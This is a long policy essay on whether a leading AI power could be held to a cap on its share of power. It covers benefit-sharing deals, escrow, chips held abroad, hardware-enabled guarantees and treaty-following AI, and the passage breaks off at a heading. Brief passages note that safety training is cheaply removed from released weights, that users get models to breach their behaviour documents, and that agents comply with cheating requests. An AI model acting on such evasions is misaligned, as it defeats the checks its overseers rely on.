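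North and Weingast think that if England had had a standing army, the Crown would have controlled it, and the country might then have developed more like France or Spain. Parliament clearly saw the danger, and Cox notes that the Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without its consent. An AI that could do the work of soldiers and police would give its owner a standing army without recruits, and the owner might not need a legislature's approval to pay for it.

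A leader's growing ability to replace people with AI threatens its compliance with a cap more than its willingness to sign one. Suppose a leader expects 90 points without a cap, but 30% of that depends on people who would abandon it if it refused a cap or broke one. Refusing would leave it with 63 points, so it signs a cap that gives it 75. Some years later, AI has replaced most of those people, and only 5% of the 90 points still depends on people. Breaking the cap would now leave the leader with 85.5 points, so it will do so unless something else would punish it. The people who cooperated in the meantime will have helped build power that the leader no longer shares.

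### What would have to stay scarce

This reason for a cap lasts as long as the leader needs things that only others can provide. Chips are the best candidate, because AI can't quickly replace the factories, machines and materials behind them, which are spread over several countries. At the growth rates that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, a year without new chips would leave a leader with 40% of the computing power it expected. But with better software, the leader could still use the chips it already had to raise its research effort tenfold that year, instead of 25-fold. To constrain the leader, its suppliers would have to cut it off early and keep supplying its rivals.

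American policy may also weaken the suppliers, because a leader that stockpiles chips or builds its own factories depends on them less each year. Forethought would offer Washington, among other benefits, a guarantee that its allies sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the joint project. This would help persuade the United States to join, but it would also leave the allies with no other buyer for those chips if the Americans later took over the project.

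Foreign customers are a weaker check. Their money helps pay for data centres now, but a leader whose AI could produce most goods at home would mainly need raw materials from abroad. Taxpayers could also lose influence over their government. The Stuart kings sought revenue that needed no parliamentary vote, and a government that drew most of its income from AI it owned would have such revenue. Elections and courts would still matter as long as the people guarding the data centres obeyed them.

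The loss of human helpers might matter less if AI systems would also refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build systems that will not assist a coup, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share strong capabilities among several institutions so that no one group has sole access. A system that refused to help would play the same role as the officers who stayed in their barracks in 1991. But unless someone else also controlled the weights, the leader could probably retrain the system quickly, which it could not have done with the officers.

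## What a leader could receive in exchange for a cap

The suppliers, customers and staff who can punish a leader for refusing a cap can also reward it for accepting one. They and the leader's rivals could offer it money, chips, access to their markets, a promise not to race, or recognition of its leading place. Such a bargain can work if the other side values the power the leader gives up more than the leader does. In the two-actor example, a 75% cap moves 15 points of power from the leader to the rival. Suppose the leader would give up each point for $10 billion a year, and the rival, which needs those points to stay independent, would pay up to $30 billion. At $20 billion a point, the rival pays $300 billion a year and each side is $150 billion better off.

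A rival that has fallen far behind may not have $300 billion a year to offer, because the leader's AI would be producing most of the new wealth. It could instead agree that the leader keeps a larger share of that wealth than of the control over AI. The leader would be rich but unable to dictate to others, which may satisfy a leader that wants power mainly for the wealth it brings.

A laggard can persuade even a clear favourite to join a treaty by offering concessions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could help enforce an AI treaty, sets the value of an equal treaty at 1 and finds that a state with an 80% chance of winning the race may still gain by joining. For example, if victory is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 0.96. If victory is worth 2, racing is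 worth 1.28, so the laggard would have to offer terms worth more than that.

### A deal for 40% of the income and 20% of the votes

Suppose a leader has a 50% chance of winning a race, each of two rivals has a 15% chance, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. The winner would get all the income from AI and all control over it. Each party values income and control equally. A deal would prevent the race and the disaster. It would give the leader 40% of the income and 20% of the votes on how to develop and use AI. Each rival would get 20% of the income and 20% of the votes, and other countries would share the remaining 20% of the income and 40% of the votes.

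| | Leader | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Value of racing | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Value of the deal, if value is proportional to share | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Value of the deal on the square-root curve | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The rivals prefer the deal in both cases. The leader prefers it only on the square-root curve, where each additional share is worth less than the last, and only because of the extra income. If it got 20% of both, the deal would be worth 0.45 to it, and the leader would race instead. A leader that valued everything in proportion to its share would sign only if cooperation doubled the total income. Open markets, steady chip supplies and an end to sabotage would raise the total, but nobody can promise that they would double it.

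The share of income a leader would demand for accepting a cap rises quickly with its chance of winning. At a 70% chance, it would want 91% of the income in return for holding only 20% of the votes. At a 50% chance, it would sign only if income made up more than about 28% of what it cared about.

### Selling shares in the leading company

Companies already separate income from control by issuing shares that earn the same dividend but carry different numbers of votes. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that AGI companies do the same. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a host government, and investors worldwide could buy their shares. In one example, the three classes of stock carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, while the other two might be open only to citizens of countries that accept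 a framework for responsible AI. Foreign countries, including strategic rivals, could buy up to perhaps 20% each.

Share classes with different voting rights could produce the deal in the worked example. If a company issued 100 shares, the leader could hold 40 one-vote shares, while the others held 49 one-vote shares and 11 ten-vote shares. The leader would then have 40% of the profits but only 40 of the 199 votes, or about 20%. But share classes can also concentrate control. If a founder held a million 1,000-vote shares and the company had also issued a billion one-vote shares, the founder would have 0.1% of the profits and half the votes. Bostrom would allow founders to receive the 1,000-vote class, so his model would not cap their power unless the company's charter also limited their votes.

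The company would gain capital and some protection against seizure by a government. If the host wanted only one AGI company, it could also offer subsidies, restrict competitors' access to chips and let the company buy those competitors. In return, the company would give outsiders a say and accept stricter oversight by its board. The host would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The host would still collect most of the tax on the profits and could ban products it considered unsafe. Foreign investors would buy shares and receive profits and votes. Bostrom hopes this would make their governments less inclined to race or to sabotage the project.

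He also expects rich and powerful shareholders to defend the company's property rights, because they would lose money if a government seized the company. Multinationals use a similar tactic when they recruit prominent local families as co-investors in countries with weak courts.

Bostrom argues that ownership of an American state project would be even more unequal than global share ownership, because 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal ownership and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and an American state project at 0.96.

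The larger weakness is that this arrangement limits the company's owners but leaves the host government with most of its power. When Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, a foreign shareholder would have kept its stake but lost access to the models. Bostrom accepts that Washington might restrict exports of the best AI, and that rivals might therefore build their own even if they had invested heavily in the American company. He thinks their investments might now make them race a little less urgently at most.

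### Shares in return for giving up the race

Members of Forethought's proposed international project would contribute money and stop frontier training outside the project. In return, they would get a share of its profits and votes. The draft treaty would require approval for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founding members 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy another 23%, though companies would get no votes. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had verifiably stayed below the training limit and had not attacked members. Half of this would be split equally and half by population.

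The United States would give up 48% of the profits and the ability to make major decisions alone. In return, it would gain other countries' money, engineers and chips, and their promise not to compete. If the shareholders who paid for their stakes also covered the 10% given out for free, the United States would bear 58% of the cost and receive 52% of the profits. The other paying shareholders would contribute about $420 billion to a $1 trillion training run.

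Forethought's proposal ties votes to equity, so China would have little influence even if it joined and bought all the shares on offer. The United States and the other founders would together hold at least 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed to make a major decision without China's support.

If China stayed out but remained in good standing, it would receive about 0.9% of the equity, assuming that almost every country qualified. It would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. That is little compensation for abandoning a national programme only about seven months behind the American one.

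*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a bargain in which many states would accept a moratorium on advanced AI while a small, vetted group of researchers worked on a single joint project. All signatories would share the benefits, but most would have little control over the research and would have to trust the people running the project.

### Pledging part of a future fortune

A company could also promise part of its profits to the world without giving anyone a vote. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies make a binding pledge before any of them has a serious prospect of enormous profits. The pledge would work like an income tax, with rates that depend on the size of the company's profits relative to the world economy.

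| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in that band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next band and $464 billion on the rest, about 10% of its profits in total. If the company had only a 1% chance of such success when it signed, the pledge's expected cost at that point would be about $650 million in today's terms, even if the payments went on forever. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argue that American courts would probably allow directors to make the pledge, because courts judge such decisions by their expected cost at the time.

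The pledge would leave the company very powerful. If its profits reached half of world output, it would give away about 22% of world output a year and keep 28%.

A company may still gain from the pledge if it makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the pledge to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. Suppose both companies value a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents. If both pledge 53% of their winnings, losing becomes less bad, so the leader can take full precautions and still win. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.79, and the rival's from 0.30 to 0.55. But if the lead were 0.5, the leader would already take full precautions, and the same pledge would cut its payoff from 1 to 0.79. A leader that far ahead therefore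 has no reason to sign unless it gets something else it values in return.

In later models too, a smaller prize reduces the pressure to race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the pressure to deploy AGI too early disappears if the winner and loser share the gains equally. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

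The size of the effect is uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three AI developers and estimates that removing the commercial prize for leading would close between 39% and more than 90% of the gap between racing and a coordinated pace. The lower figure applies if the developers already account for the danger they pose to one another. Under a different assumption about the risk, the range falls to 20–69%. The paper also finds that a common rule reduces risk much more than one developer's restraint, so a leader would gain little safety by pledging alone.

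### Why a leading state might share

Governments may have their own reasons to share the gains from AI. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that a leading state could make access to AI conditional on safety rules, or offer access to win support for export controls and a larger market for its companies. They compare this with the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which promoted the peaceful use of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) considers a harsher version, in which treaty members would restrict trade in AI products with states that do not meet the treaty's standards.

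A leader that shares chips or training methods helps its rivals catch up, and Dennis and colleagues warn that this could make a laggard more willing to race. Paying in money is less risky, although a rival could spend it on chips. Money is also more useful to poor countries than AI tools they lack the electricity or internet access to run.

Countries may think they owe nothing in return for a share of the gains. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which it distinguishes from a right to a say in how the technology is governed. It contrasts a London family that kept its invention of obstetric forceps secret for more than a century, leading to many deaths, with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free. A government that accepted this argument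 would think the leader already owed it a share, so it might refuse to give up its own AI programme in exchange. Sharing the gains could still help the leader win recognition as a legitimate power.

### Income can buy back control

A leader that keeps a large income can spend it on chips, weapons and influence. Suppose the leader in the worked example invests half of its 40% in these things, while everyone else invests a quarter of their 60%. The leader would then make 57% of the new investment each year with only 20% of the votes. Bostrom acknowledges that a large enough gap in economic growth would probably become a gap in military power too.

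A lasting cap would therefore have to limit the leader's chips and weapons as well as its votes. But the more purchases the cap forbids, the less the income is worth to a leader that wants money for power. Bostrom adds that many people and governments care about their position relative to others, however rich they become. They would not accept wealth instead of being in charge.

### Payments that fall due after the race

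Most of these bargains promise others a share of profits that will arrive only after AI has succeeded. By then the leader may be strong enough not to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company could evade its pledge through contract loopholes or accounting tricks, or refuse to honour it. They think careful drafting would help with the loopholes but could not by itself stop a company determined to break its pledge. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns but has since moved away from that limit.

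Bova and colleagues are more optimistic because, in their model, companies usually have little to gain by abandoning a pledge during the race. They concede that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it, so their result is little evidence that a winner would keep its pledge.

A rival might accept the deal even if it doubts that the leader will honour it. On the square-root curve, each rival in the worked example prefers the deal as long as it thinks the leader has more than about a one-in-three chance of keeping its word. But the leader would receive its rewards, such as foreign investment and an end to competing projects, before it had to share anything. Rivals could reduce the risk of being cheated by paying gradually. Forethought proposes selling the project's equity in stages to fund successive training runs, so that buyers who saw the leader breaking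 its promises could stop paying while it still needed their money.

### Rivals that want security more than money

The worked example assumes that a rival's 20% of the votes gives it real influence over AI. If the rival doubts this, and control makes up 80% of what it cares about, the deal is worth 0.09 to it, less than the 0.15 it expects from racing. Even 50% of all the income would raise the deal's value only to 0.14, still less than racing.

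Any offer to such a rival would have to include security. Bostrom suggests adding arms control agreements and non-aggression pacts to his model, and Forethought would have members promise not to use AI against other countries' sovereignty. A frightened rival would want more than another promise, such as limits on the leader's weapons that it could verify through inspections. Those limits would take away some of the power the leader had hoped to keep.

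### Countries left outside

A deal that satisfies the leader and its main rivals can still leave other countries with reasons to resist it. The United States was at first the dominant member of Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which Forethought bases its plan. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a competing system, Intersputnik, and several countries launched their own satellites.

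As AI became more valuable, being cut off from AI trade would hurt a country more, which would strengthen its incentive to comply. But a capable country could also gain more by building its own models or stealing someone else's. Dennis and colleagues note a similar tension in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious over time.

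A leader could include small and poor countries without giving up much. Forethought's plan sets aside 10% of equity for countries in good standing, which would reduce the United States' stake by only about six percentage points if every paying shareholder gave up the same proportion. For a poor country with no prospect of building frontier AI, even a small share could be worth more than staying outside. A nuclear-armed state with its own AI industry has more to lose by stopping development, and it could do more damage if it refused.

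## How a cap could hold after the leader pulls ahead

Payments, votes and promises of security can persuade a leader to sign a cap, but they will keep it in compliance only if they still matter to it once it is much stronger. Patell and Guest describe two reasons they may not. In the power shift problem, a penalty that deters the leader today may be trivial to it later. In the type shift problem, new people may take charge of a restrained leader, or the same people may want more once domination is possible. Both problems are familiar from arms control. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union under President Nixon in 1972 and left it under President George W. Bush in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

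Patell and Guest discuss a state's promise, made before it has overwhelming AI, not to use such AI to threaten its rivals' survival. A cap should be somewhat easier to defend, because a leader whose share creeps from 75 to 80 points breaks it while its rival still has 20 points to respond with. But this doesn't help the rival if the leader jumps straight from 75 to 90 or gets there in secret.

A rival that believes the current leader is sincere must still allow for a change of heart. In a model by Patell and Guest, it holds back from a preventive attack only if

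p ≤ c / V

where p is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains a decisive advantage, c is what a war now would cost the rival, and V is what the rival would lose if the leader crushed it. If the war would cost 10 and being crushed would cost 100, the rival holds back as long as p is at most 10%. Suppose each American presidential election has a 5% chance of bringing in someone who would break the cap. The chance that this happens at least once is 9.75% over two elections and 14.3% over three. The rival would then trust a deal that had to last eight years, but not one that had to last twelve.

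### What a rival can learn from a costly promise

A rival learns little from a leader's promise alone, since an aggressive leader would make the same promise. A costly signal should be harder to fake because the sender has to give something up. Patell and Guest examine four kinds, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek. The standard examples mostly involve states that want to show they will fight, but a leader could use the same kinds of signal to show that it will hold back.

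Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 15 points by breaking the cap, and a restrained leader would gain nothing. Suppose also that the rival will attack any leader that sends no signal, and that the leader would lose 30 points in the war.

| Signal | Standard example | When the sender pays | What the rival learns about a capped leader | Could an aggressive leader imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
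| Tying hands | A public promise that voters and allies will remember | Only if it breaks its word | A breach would cost it something | Yes, but it would then comply if the cost were above 15 |
| Sunk cost | Mobilising troops | Now, whatever it does later | It wants to avoid an attack | Yes, at any price a restrained leader would pay |
| Installment cost | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's country | Later, whatever it does | It wants to avoid an attack | Yes, at any price a restrained leader would pay |
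| Reducible cost | Building bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it does what it signalled | A breach would forfeit the refund | Yes, but it would then comply if the refund were above 15 |

Sunk costs can't show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader has more to gain from being left alone. It would pay up to 45 points to prevent the attack, 30 to avoid war and 15 for what it could take later. A restrained leader would pay at most 30, so an aggressive leader would match any payment a restrained one would make. The spending also doesn't affect whether the leader later complies, because the money is gone either way. Installments have the same weakness, since an aggressive leader would pay them to gain time.

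Tying hands, by contrast, penalizes the leader only if it breaks the cap. In the model, an aggressive leader gains 15 from breaking the cap, before any penalty. It would still gain 5 if the penalty were 10, but it would lose 5 if the penalty were 20, so it would comply and the rival wouldn't need to know whether the leader is aggressive. The promise holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the aggressive leader's gain.

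Ordinary political penalties are probably too small to hold a dominant state to a cap. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need those dealings. Breaking the promise would still damage its reputation, but that is unlikely to outweigh the benefits of world dominance.

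Domestic laws could make a breach harder, depending on how Congress drafts them. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict, which it defined as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A strike by AI-run weapons might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. The rules on covert action also have gaps. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can inform only eight members of Congress, and can continue to withhold the information from the wider intelligence committees after 180 days by notifying the same eight again.

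### A trillion dollars in someone else's hands

Reducible costs are more promising because they don't depend on anyone's anger. The leader could put assets in escrow, where a third party holds them and the leader loses them if it breaks its promise.

Suppose the United States, with an economy of $30 trillion a year, deposits $1 trillion abroad and loses it if it breaks the cap. Suppose also that breaking the cap is worth 2% of a year's output. Today the United States would gain $0.6 trillion and lose $1 trillion, so it complies. If AI makes its economy ten times as large, it would gain $6 trillion and still lose only $1 trillion.

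The leader could add to the deposit as it grew. Keeping the deposit at 3% would take another $9 trillion. The leader could stop paying at any point, but a missed payment would at least warn the rival early. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as historical artifacts, though few governments would give up world dominance to recover them. Dollars would be an especially poor deposit, because the government that issues them could create replacements.

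The date of repayment is another difficulty. If the third party had to return the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then and break the cap the next day. Patell and Guest instead propose returning it a set number of years after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI. This would give rivals limited time to catch up or negotiate something better.

### Chips abroad

Patell and Guest think computing power would make a better deposit than money. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. It would never need them back, so the repayment date would no longer be a problem. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Chips would also hold their importance better than cash, because a leader's power in an AI economy would depend partly on computing.

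Some Chinese companies already depend on chips abroad, though not to reassure anyone. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, describes how they train AI models on computing power rented in foreign data centres equipped with Nvidia chips. Remote use is therefore practical, but it leaves the user exposed to other states' decisions. The tighter American chip restrictions of November 2026 covered shipments to countries where Chinese companies had found this computing power, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

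In the two-actor example, a breach takes the leader from 75 points to 90. If its power is proportional to its chips, the leader no longer gains from a breach once the host can destroy more than a sixth of them. If power is the square root of chips times know-how, as in the earlier example, the host would need to be able to destroy about 31%. If the leader had an even chance of saving its chips, the share at risk would have to rise to a third in the first case and 56% in the second.

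A strong leader might save its chips abroad by force or by hacking the host. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw the leader attack a rival, so the leader would have to strike the host and the rival at once. But a leader can break a cap without attacking anyone. If a third of its chips are abroad and it quietly triples the number at home, only a seventh of its chips are then at risk, which is too few to deter it even if it could not save them. Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips at home as well.

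The host would also gain leverage over the leader in disputes unrelated to the cap, so the leader would want to spread its chips among several hosts. Its rivals would want hosts that the leader couldn't buy off or intimidate.

### Pooling the sources of power

A foreclosure guarantee is a step taken now that makes a later breach difficult or impossible, not just harmful to the party that breaches. The closest historical model is the European Coal and Steel Community, the 1951 pact that put French and West German coal and steel under a common authority. Chadefaux notes that arms control in the 1930s had failed to prevent Germany's rise. The Community's founders therefore focused on the industries that produced weapons. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, wanted to make war "not only unthinkable but materially impossible".

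The authority could fine offenders but not stop them by force, so it mainly provided warning. The rules were precise enough that any sustained violation had to be deliberate and would therefore have revealed hostile intentions. Members also gained a shared market.

Other things besides pooling probably restrained West Germany. It signed as a recently defeated country with foreign troops on its soil, and the United States stayed in Europe as West Germany's economy recovered. An AI leader that joined a similar body would be in a strong position and would have no foreign troops on its territory.

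The AI equivalent would be a common authority over chip factories, chipmaking machines and large data centres. No such body exists, but one could build on a chip supply chain that is already spread over several countries. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that states could deliberately keep it spread out, so that none of them could make frontier chips alone. But while an army needs more steel to replace lost tanks, a leader that seized a trained model could copy it as often as it liked and run the copies on the chips it already had.

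### Giving others the same AI

A leader is less able to break away if its rivals can use the same models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could agree to sell one another access to their leading models at a market price. Secure chips could let a foreign government use a model privately, while preventing it from copying the weights and preventing the developer from withdrawing access. In a stricter version, chips would not run a new model until its developer had shared it. That is hard to arrange without a trusted third party.

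Current practice is far from guaranteeing access to a shared model. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users. Even guaranteed access would leave a large gap. By Epoch AI's figures, American companies own roughly 14 times as much advanced computing power as Chinese ones, so they could run roughly 14 times as many copies of the model.

Rivals could instead hold a veto. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing by refusing to renew its operating licences. They expect states to use this mainly as leverage to make a leader slow down or share technology. They compare it to the balance of sabotage described by Hendrycks and colleagues, with less risk of explosions. The leader would have an incentive to build unlicensed chips in secret before anyone used the veto.

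### Chips that enforce the limit

Operating licences would require new hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes its two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The processor would sit with the AI chip and check what the chip was doing, while the enclosure would protect both from tampering. Such a chip could, for example, block the training of a model that used more than an agreed amount of computing.

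In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, the chips would accept a new rule only if every state on a list had signed it cryptographically, so the leader could not drop the limit alone. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, forcing everyone to install the latest version. If the states couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones. A state with its own chip industry could still leave by making chips without the processor, but only gradually, so others would have time to react.

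Each side would suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. For two hostile blocs, they suggest putting a processor from each on every chip and locking the device if the two disagree. Factories would also need outside inspectors. If the inspectors examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 rigged chips, but less than a 10% chance if there were only 100. A hundred chips are too few to train a frontier model, but one may be enough to steal a powerful model from the protected system.

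The worst failure would be for one state to secretly find a way to unlock its own chips and then refuse to sign any rule that would close the gap. That state would escape the limit while the same hardware held everyone else to it. Aarne and Petrie therefore think it would often be safer to use the chips only to verify compliance, because the victims of cheating could then abandon the limit immediately. But if a breach could bring victory or catastrophe before anyone could respond, they think rules that nobody can switch off quickly are safer.

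Even an agreement that allows a quick response becomes harder to sustain as the value of winning grows. Aarne and Petrie estimate that both sides would stay in if they saw roughly a 10% risk of catastrophe from racing, assuming that victory is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that whoever breaks it first has a 75% chance of winning. If victory were worth three times as much as the agreement, and a catastrophe were as bad as losing, the risk would have to be above 56%.

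### What hardware can do in 2026

This technology could take several years to develop, according to an estimate by its proponents that Patell and Guest cite. Washington is currently working on a simpler problem, locating exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to the annual defence bill, would require exporters to locate them using inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

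CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking tool, which covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is a small number compared with the estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents available to OpenAI alone.

The bill may also be easy to evade. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version passed by a House committee would accept "periodic" audits, which might give a smuggler time to move the chips back before inspectors arrived. The Commerce Department could also wait up to a year before requiring any security mechanism. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection to announced inspections is standard in arms control.

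Tracking can locate a chip but can't switch it off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which every advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would be close to the mechanism Aarne and Petrie describe, except that the US government would hold the key. Washington could then restrain foreign owners of American chips, but the same hardware could restrain the United States only if other governments held some of the keys.

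### AI systems that refuse

A leader could also limit what its AI systems will do. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If a state relied on such agents for much of its work, it would find the treaty hard to break. Maas and Olasunkanmi think this could also make promises to share the benefits of AI more believable.

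Maas and Olasunkanmi also argue that ordinary AI agents will make treaties less reliable. An agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty without an explicit order, and the government could deny responsibility. The agent would have no conscience or career to restrain it, and would be less likely than an official to leak the violation. They cite experiments in which people who delegated tasks to machines behaved more dishonestly, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human helpers did.

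A developer can remove a limit trained into its model by retraining it. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Such training is also unreliable even when nobody tampers with it. Developers already publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and users keep finding ways to make the models behave otherwise. Developers could easily add respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents, but doing so would only be a weak signal.

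A rival would have to verify both that the leader's known systems refuse as promised and that the leader has no secret system that would obey. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers whether competing AI systems could jointly build a more capable one to judge whether each of them was sincere. It suggests that this may be difficult and take many resources. Researchers have billions of neurons each, yet they still understand little of how the 302-neuron nervous system of one worm species works.

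Refusal could also fail without any dishonesty. A system that rejected every request to design a weapon might still invent a better sensor for studying the oceans, which the navy could use to find submarines. Limits broad enough to prevent this would block much useful research.

Newer systems pose a similar problem, because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build another unless the new one had the same limits. If each generation passed the limits on correctly 98% of the time, the limits would have a 67% chance of surviving 20 generations. If AI comes to do most AI research, 20 generations might not take long.

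### Weapons that can only defend

Limits on weapons would leave the leader's AI free for other work. Patell and Guest revive the engineer Eric Drexler's 1980s idea of an active shield, a weapon with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use in attack. A simple version might be a missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. The United States already fits some nuclear weapons with locks that prevent unauthorised use, but the government keeps the codes, whereas an active shield would have to constrain the government itself.

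No state has built a system like this that its rivals trust. The leader could get around it by keeping enough ordinary weapons, building new ones in secret or making the shield falsely detect an enemy attack. An enemy might also trick it into staying locked during a real attack. Each side would therefore have an incentive to propose triggers that it secretly knew how to trick. A lock that depends only on a missile's location would be harder to fool than one that depends on who started a war.

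Patell and Guest also consider a device that would shut down the leader's data centres or weapons if it attacked. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically if a party reported serious non-compliance, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Even an automatic penalty depended on other states to carry it out. A device that shut down data centres would not need their cooperation, but a false alarm could cripple an innocent country.

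A leader would more readily accept limits on particular weapons than a cap on its overall power. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a promise not to undermine others' nuclear deterrents, because it would let them keep most of the benefits of their lead. But such a promise can cover only threats that people can foresee when they write it. By the time an unexpected weapon appeared, the laggard might be too weak to renegotiate.

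### Whether weak measures add up

Patell and Guest concede that each of their near-term proposals would probably be inadequate on its own, but think that several together might reassure a rival. They include regular diplomacy, officials with a record of restraint, closer oversight of secret weapons programmes and more power for Congress over the use of force.

Suppose a leader adopts five measures, each with a 30% chance of stopping a breach of the cap. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 83%. But they may share a weakness, such as relying on people the leader will stop needing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this weakness makes all five useless, and that otherwise each has an independent 60% chance of working. Each measure still has a 30% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works falls to 49%.

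The result also depends on how likely the rival already thought it was to be crushed. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to crush its rivals. If it gives each of these a 50% chance, given the ones before it, it puts its chance of being crushed at 12.5% before the leader does anything. The table shows the rival's estimate of this chance. In the earlier example, it would attack if the estimate were above 10%.

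| | No measures | Five measures that fail independently | Five measures with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is certain of the danger | 100% | 17% | 51% |
| Rival has all three doubts | 12.5% | 2% | 6% |

The measures stop the attack only if the rival has doubts. Patell and Guest similarly conclude that a leader would find it very hard to prove its restraint to a rival that was sure the leader would win and had bad intentions, but much easier to prove it to one that wasn't. By these numbers, it is also better to combine measures that fail for different reasons. Chips abroad restrain the leader only if the host country is willing to stand up to it, while a law on the use of force depends on Congress, so a leader that outgrew one of these restraints might still face the other.

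Some measures could make matters worse. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons might lead a rival to expect such weapons. If the rival then raised its estimate of each of the three conditions from 50% to 70%, the danger would rise to 34% before any measures. With the shared weakness, the measures would reduce it only to 17%, and the rival would attack.

### Limits that nobody can change

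The measures that would most reassure a rival are also the hardest to correct. If developers learned to make an AI system's behaviour permanent through every later generation, they could lock in a badly chosen or malicious rule as firmly as a good one. Patell and Guest add that safety researchers often consider the ability to change a system's goals essential for preventing accidents, and this technique would deliberately remove that ability.

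A drafting error made in good faith could also do lasting harm. If a treaty permanently defined power in terms of chips and another resource later became decisive, a leader could comply fully and still dominate.

Rules that expire, as in Aarne and Petrie's design, would let the signatories correct mistakes together without letting any of them leave alone. But the more states that have to agree, the harder it is to tighten a rule, and the most risk-tolerant member can block the rest. Also, a leader that could bribe or threaten the other signatories into signing a weaker limit would not need to break into the chips.

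## How AI developers' limits on themselves have held

AI developers have already tried to limit themselves, usually through promises they could change without anyone else's consent. These promises concern profits, precautions and the pace of development, and a cap on power would be a much larger concession. But each promise required a company to give up something it might later want, so they help test whether a developer can bind itself.

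### OpenAI's limit on profits

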